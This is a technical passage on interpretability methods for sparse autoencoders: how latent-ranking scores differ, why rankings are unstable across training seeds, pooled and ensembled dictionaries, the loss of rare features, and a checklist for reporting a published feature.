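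A latent that matters for reconstruction may still have little effect on what the language model does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo, Li and Chen ranked latents by a score based on how activations vary with the model's output across prompts. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example as an illustration after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked latent has a larger effect than a higher-ranked one.

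Their broader results do support a different score. For a model output $F$, such as the log-probability of the right answer, the effect of ablating latent $i$ is approximately

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t z_{t,i}\; d_i \cdot \nabla_t F\Big],$$

where $\nabla_t F$ is the gradient with respect to the activation vector at token $t$. One backward pass per prompt gives this estimate for every latent. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, it predicted the direction of a single ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit to the activations were right in only 17% to 35%. Sets of latents chosen by the gradient score also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

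People looking for a particular concept need another kind of score. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) rank latents by how much more strongly they fire inside a given chemical group than elsewhere in the same molecule. In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) use three relevance scores to select latents from a fluid-flow model. Each score produces a valid order of the same dictionary, so "the top 50 features" means little unless the author names the score and the data used to compute it.

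### When latents overlap

Scores for single latents can mislead when latents work together. If training has again set the strengths optimally and the remaining activations don't change, deleting a set $S$ of latents adds an error of

$$\sum_{i \in S}\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] + \sum_{i \ne j \in S}(d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j].$$

Any ranking of single latents omits the second sum. Suppose two latents share the direction $(1, 0)$ and each fires with strength 1 on the input $(2, 0)$. Deleting either one adds a squared error of 1, but deleting both adds 4, so each latent looks less important than the feature they share.

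Conversely, two latents can each look important when deleted alone, even though deleting both adds less error. Suppose the input is $(0.56, 0)$ and two latents with directions $(0.28, 0.96)$ and $(0.28, -0.96)$ are both active with strength 1. Their vertical parts cancel, so they reconstruct the input exactly. Deleting one adds a squared error of 1, mostly because the other's vertical part is no longer cancelled. Deleting both adds only $0.56^2 \approx 0.31$.

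Delisle and Tan (2026) found this pattern at the top of importance rankings in real SAEs, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Language models often produce extremely large values at a few positions, and these can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from many groups of partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, and the group differs from seed to seed.

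They ranked the latents of ten models' SAEs by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction loss. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run at a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In GPT-2 and three other models, removing only the part of a top latent perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average loss increase, as expected if ablation mainly disrupts a cancellation.

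An L1 penalty should discourage such groups. In the example, the cancelling pair has a total activation of 2, while a single latent along $(1, 0)$ would need an activation of only 0.56. Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, and the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan use a simpler fix that can be applied to an already trained SAE. They drop every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7% to 4% of the live latents, and rank the rest. In GPT-2, 77.5% of the new top 50 had a match in another run. The new top 50 had only about a seventh of the original top 50's average effect on the loss, but they were more useful for intervention. The success rate of switching the model between "is" and "are" by editing five latents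 rose from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B, by 9 percentage points on GPT-2, and by 4 points on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The problem doesn't affect every model. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents already had matches. The result also depends on the ablation method. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with other nonzero values from its own distribution instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match without any fix, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

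Mean squared activation probably has the same weakness as ablation, because latents that reconstruct a very large component need large activations. Before ranking by either score, it is worth checking how much variance lies along the first principal component.

### Sorted position is a poor name

If two SAEs are shuffled copies of each other, sorting each one's latents by the same statistic on the same data puts them in the same order without any matching. The only exceptions are latents with tied values.

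Near-ties make a latent's position in the ranking unreliable for independent runs. If mean squared activation falls as rank to the power −1.2, which is within the range that Peter and Søgaard measured, neighbouring latents around rank 10,000 differ by about 0.01%. A latent near that rank that fires on 0.4% of tokens fires about 400 times in a sample of 100,000, so its measured mean squared activation has a sampling error of at least 5%. A 5% error moves the latent by about 400 places.

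Latents change rank even when the same dictionary is measured twice. A second training run also changes the latents themselves. If it splits one common latent into two weaker ones, for instance, many others change rank. Sorting by frequency or importance is convenient for browsing a dictionary, but finding a latent's counterpart in another run requires matching by direction or activations.

The latents' original positions are no better. Peter and Søgaard report that similar latents in an ordinary TopK SAE tend to have nearby indices, and they attribute this to the random starting weights. But exchangeable starting weights don't make any two positions more closely related than any other two. The pattern may instead arise because their calculation counted each latent among its own five nearest neighbours, which would make the neighbours' average index correlate with the latent's own.

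### Keeping latents that recur

With several runs, one can rank latents by reappearance rate, the share of other runs that contain a matching latent. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, keeping only latents found in at least 95% of the other runs would leave about 8,500 of 16,384.

Few people can train 96 SAEs, and a strict rule with fewer runs makes more mistakes. Suppose there are five other runs and we keep only latents with a match in all five. A latent with a true rate of 0.9 passes with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the rule discards about 40% of such latents. A latent with a true rate of 0.5 passes 3% of the time. Requiring four matches out of five would keep 92% of latents with a rate of 0.9 and 19% of those with a rate of 0.5. These errors should be less common in practice, because most of the GPT-2 latents had rates near 0 or 1.

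Selecting the latents with the highest measured rates also favours those whose rates were high by chance in the runs used for selection. With only three other runs, a latent with a true rate of 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of a measured rate of 1. The published rate should come from seeds not used for selection.

Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary extends this idea by choosing latents from all runs, not just one. They go through the decoder directions in order and add each one to the pool unless its cosine with a direction already there is at least 0.7. The result can depend on the order. With directions at 0°, 40° and 80°, starting with 0° excludes 40° but keeps 80°, for a pool of two, while starting with 40° excludes both of the others, for a pool of one.

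After about 2 million tokens of training, the SAE built from this pool did slightly better than an ordinary TopK SAE at detecting concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at automatic explanation (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that ablate latents to remove information (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). These differences are small, so selecting for reproducibility did little harm to performance.

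### Ensembles

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every latent from every run. Their first method, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. Because each reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, this average is the output of one large SAE, whose dictionary and code are

$$D = [\,D^{(1)} \cdots D^{(J)}\,], \qquad z = \tfrac{1}{J}\,(z^{(1)}, \ldots, z^{(J)}).$$

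Their second method, boosting, trains the SAEs one after another, each on the error the previous ones left, and adds up their reconstructions. This gives the combined dictionary a coarse order, since latents from the first SAE come before those from the second, but the order within each SAE remains arbitrary.

The comparison was between ensembles of eight SAEs and a single expanded SAE with the same total number of latents and similar sparsity. Stability here is the mean cosine similarity between a latent and its best match anywhere in four other runs of the same method.

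| Method | Pythia-160M: variance explained | Pythia-160M: stability | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Gemma 2 2B: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded SAE | 98.7% | 0.20 | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Naive bagging | 92.9% | 0.73 | 97.4% | 0.63 |
| Boosting | 99.8% | 0.68 | 99.5% | 0.58 |

The expanded SAE is a weak baseline for stability. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, a direction's best match among 100,000 random ones typically has a cosine of about 0.16, and among 10 million about 0.19. The expanded SAE's stability of 0.20 is therefore not far above chance, which suggests that most of its latents had barely trained.

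A naively bagged ensemble would score higher than its own members, even though bagging doesn't change their latents, because each latent has more chances to match. A single SAE's latents can match latents in four other SAEs, but the ensemble's latents can match those in four ensembles of eight, or 32 SAEs. If a latent has an independent 10% chance of a match in each SAE, it has a 34% chance of at least one match in four SAEs and a 97% chance in 32.

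Bagging also fills the dictionary with near-copies, which is a problem when a method can select only a fixed number of latents. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by ablating 20 latents. For professors and nurses, the score was 0.066 with boosting, 0.047 with the expanded SAE and 0.021 with bagging, where 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. They suggest that copies of the same gender features took up the 20 latents. All three scores are low, so the result is a reason to remove duplicates but only weak evidence for boosting.

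An ensemble suits someone who wants the widest coverage of features and has the resources to run every SAE. A pooled dictionary is better for producing a fixed-size list of distinct features that recur.

### The risk of losing rare features

Every cut described here tends to remove rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, with an activation of 50. Its mean squared activation is 0.025, well below the 0.10 of latent A. It has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, and would then be indistinguishable from a dead latent in the ranking. Selecting by reappearance makes this worse, since rare latents also tend to match less often across runs.

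Discarding unstable latents seems to lose little on average, since zeroing them did little harm in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have an explanation that perfectly predicted which passages would activate them. An SAE built from the least reproducible directions reconstructed worse after brief training than one that started from random weights.

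Delisle and Tan's top-50 result seems to conflict with this, because the latents with the largest effects were mostly unstable. But the groups that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of live latents, and averages over random groups can hide a few extreme cases. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalised the activations before training, which may have made the dominant direction less of a problem.

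A researcher may still need a latent for a rare behaviour, such as deception or knowledge of a particular weapon, so it makes sense to compute the ranking on text that contains the behaviour and to keep the discarded latents available for others to search. If an unstable latent turns out to matter, researchers can compare several seeds to check whether related latents in other runs cover the same inputs.

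### Stable conclusions from unstable latents

SAEs can support the same conclusion about what a network represents even when they learn different latents. *PhysSAE* trains three networks from different seeds on each of six differential equations, and three SAEs on each network. Between SAEs for the same network, only 1.5% of latents had a match above 0.7. Yet for every equation, some latent closely followed a physical quantity, such as the position along a travelling wave. The best correlation averaged between 0.68 and 0.94 depending on the equation, and its standard deviation across networks was at most 0.052. Each value is the best over several quantities and seeds, which reduces its variation.

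*PhysSAE* makes a similar claim about interventions, describing the localisation of their effects as stable even though the dictionaries aren't. It measures the smallest share of the domain (all positions and times) that contains 80% of the effect of ablating a latent. This share averaged 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components.

Part of this stability is built into the measure. The SAE reads the last hidden layer, which a fixed linear map $W_{\text{out}}$ turns into the output, so ablating latent $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

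$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{\text{out}}\, d_k .$$

The decoder direction affects only the overall size of the change. The location of the change depends entirely on where the latent fires, so two latents with unrelated directions but the same firing pattern get the same score. This also favours the SAE in the comparison, because principal components are rarely exactly zero, while an average latent here is inactive on more than 70% of the domain.

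The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim. The interventions use one SAE per network, so they test variation across networks but not across SAE seeds. The text reports a spread across networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results table gives standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.33 across concepts and seeds. For four equations, ablating control latents with similar activation levels had a more concentrated effect than ablating the latents that tracked the physical quantity. Repeating the interventions with the other two SAEs for each network would test the claim directly.

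*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) shows why it matters to repeat feature selection on SAEs trained with different seeds. It studies AION-1, which receives a galaxy image and a map marking the galaxy's location. A wrong map badly distorts the model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness. For three SAEs that differed only in their seed, steering vectors built from the latents that responded most to a correct map restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the estimate. A much simpler vector, the difference between the average activations with correct and wrong maps, restored 64.3%.

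If the researchers had used only one seed, they could have concluded that the SAE nearly equalled the simple method or that it was far worse, depending on the seed. They could not have used reconstruction error to decide which SAE to trust. Of the 15 SAEs they trained, the one with the lowest error restored 53.5%, while the best for steering restored 74.7% and had a higher error than average.

### What to report when publishing a feature

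A reader who wants to find a published feature again, or to judge whether it is more than an artefact of one training run, needs the following:

1. The exact SAE and the latent's index in it. This means the language model, the layer, the SAE release or file, its width and its $k$ or sparsity penalty. If someone has sorted or cut the dictionary, the original index should appear too.
2. The decoder direction as a file of numbers, scaled to length 1, along with the encoder row, bias and any threshold. The direction lets others search their own dictionaries, and the encoder parameters let them reproduce the activations.
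3. How the author found the latent, including the ranking score, the text used to compute it and how many candidates the author considered.
4. The number of other seeds checked and how many contained a match. It should be clear whether the runs shared starting weights or data order, and whether the author used the same seeds to select the latent.
5. The matching rule and threshold, such as nearest neighbour by signed decoder cosine with a cutoff of 0.7. The actual cosines are more useful than a count alone, because 0.71 and 0.97 both pass.
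6. The chance level for that rule, given the width and the number of dimensions, preferably from random or shuffled dictionaries put through the same procedure.
7. A functional test on new data. For a label, this could be how well the old explanation predicts the matched latent's activations. For an intervention, it should compare the effects of ablating or steering each matched latent, and report the seeds in which the effect failed to appear.
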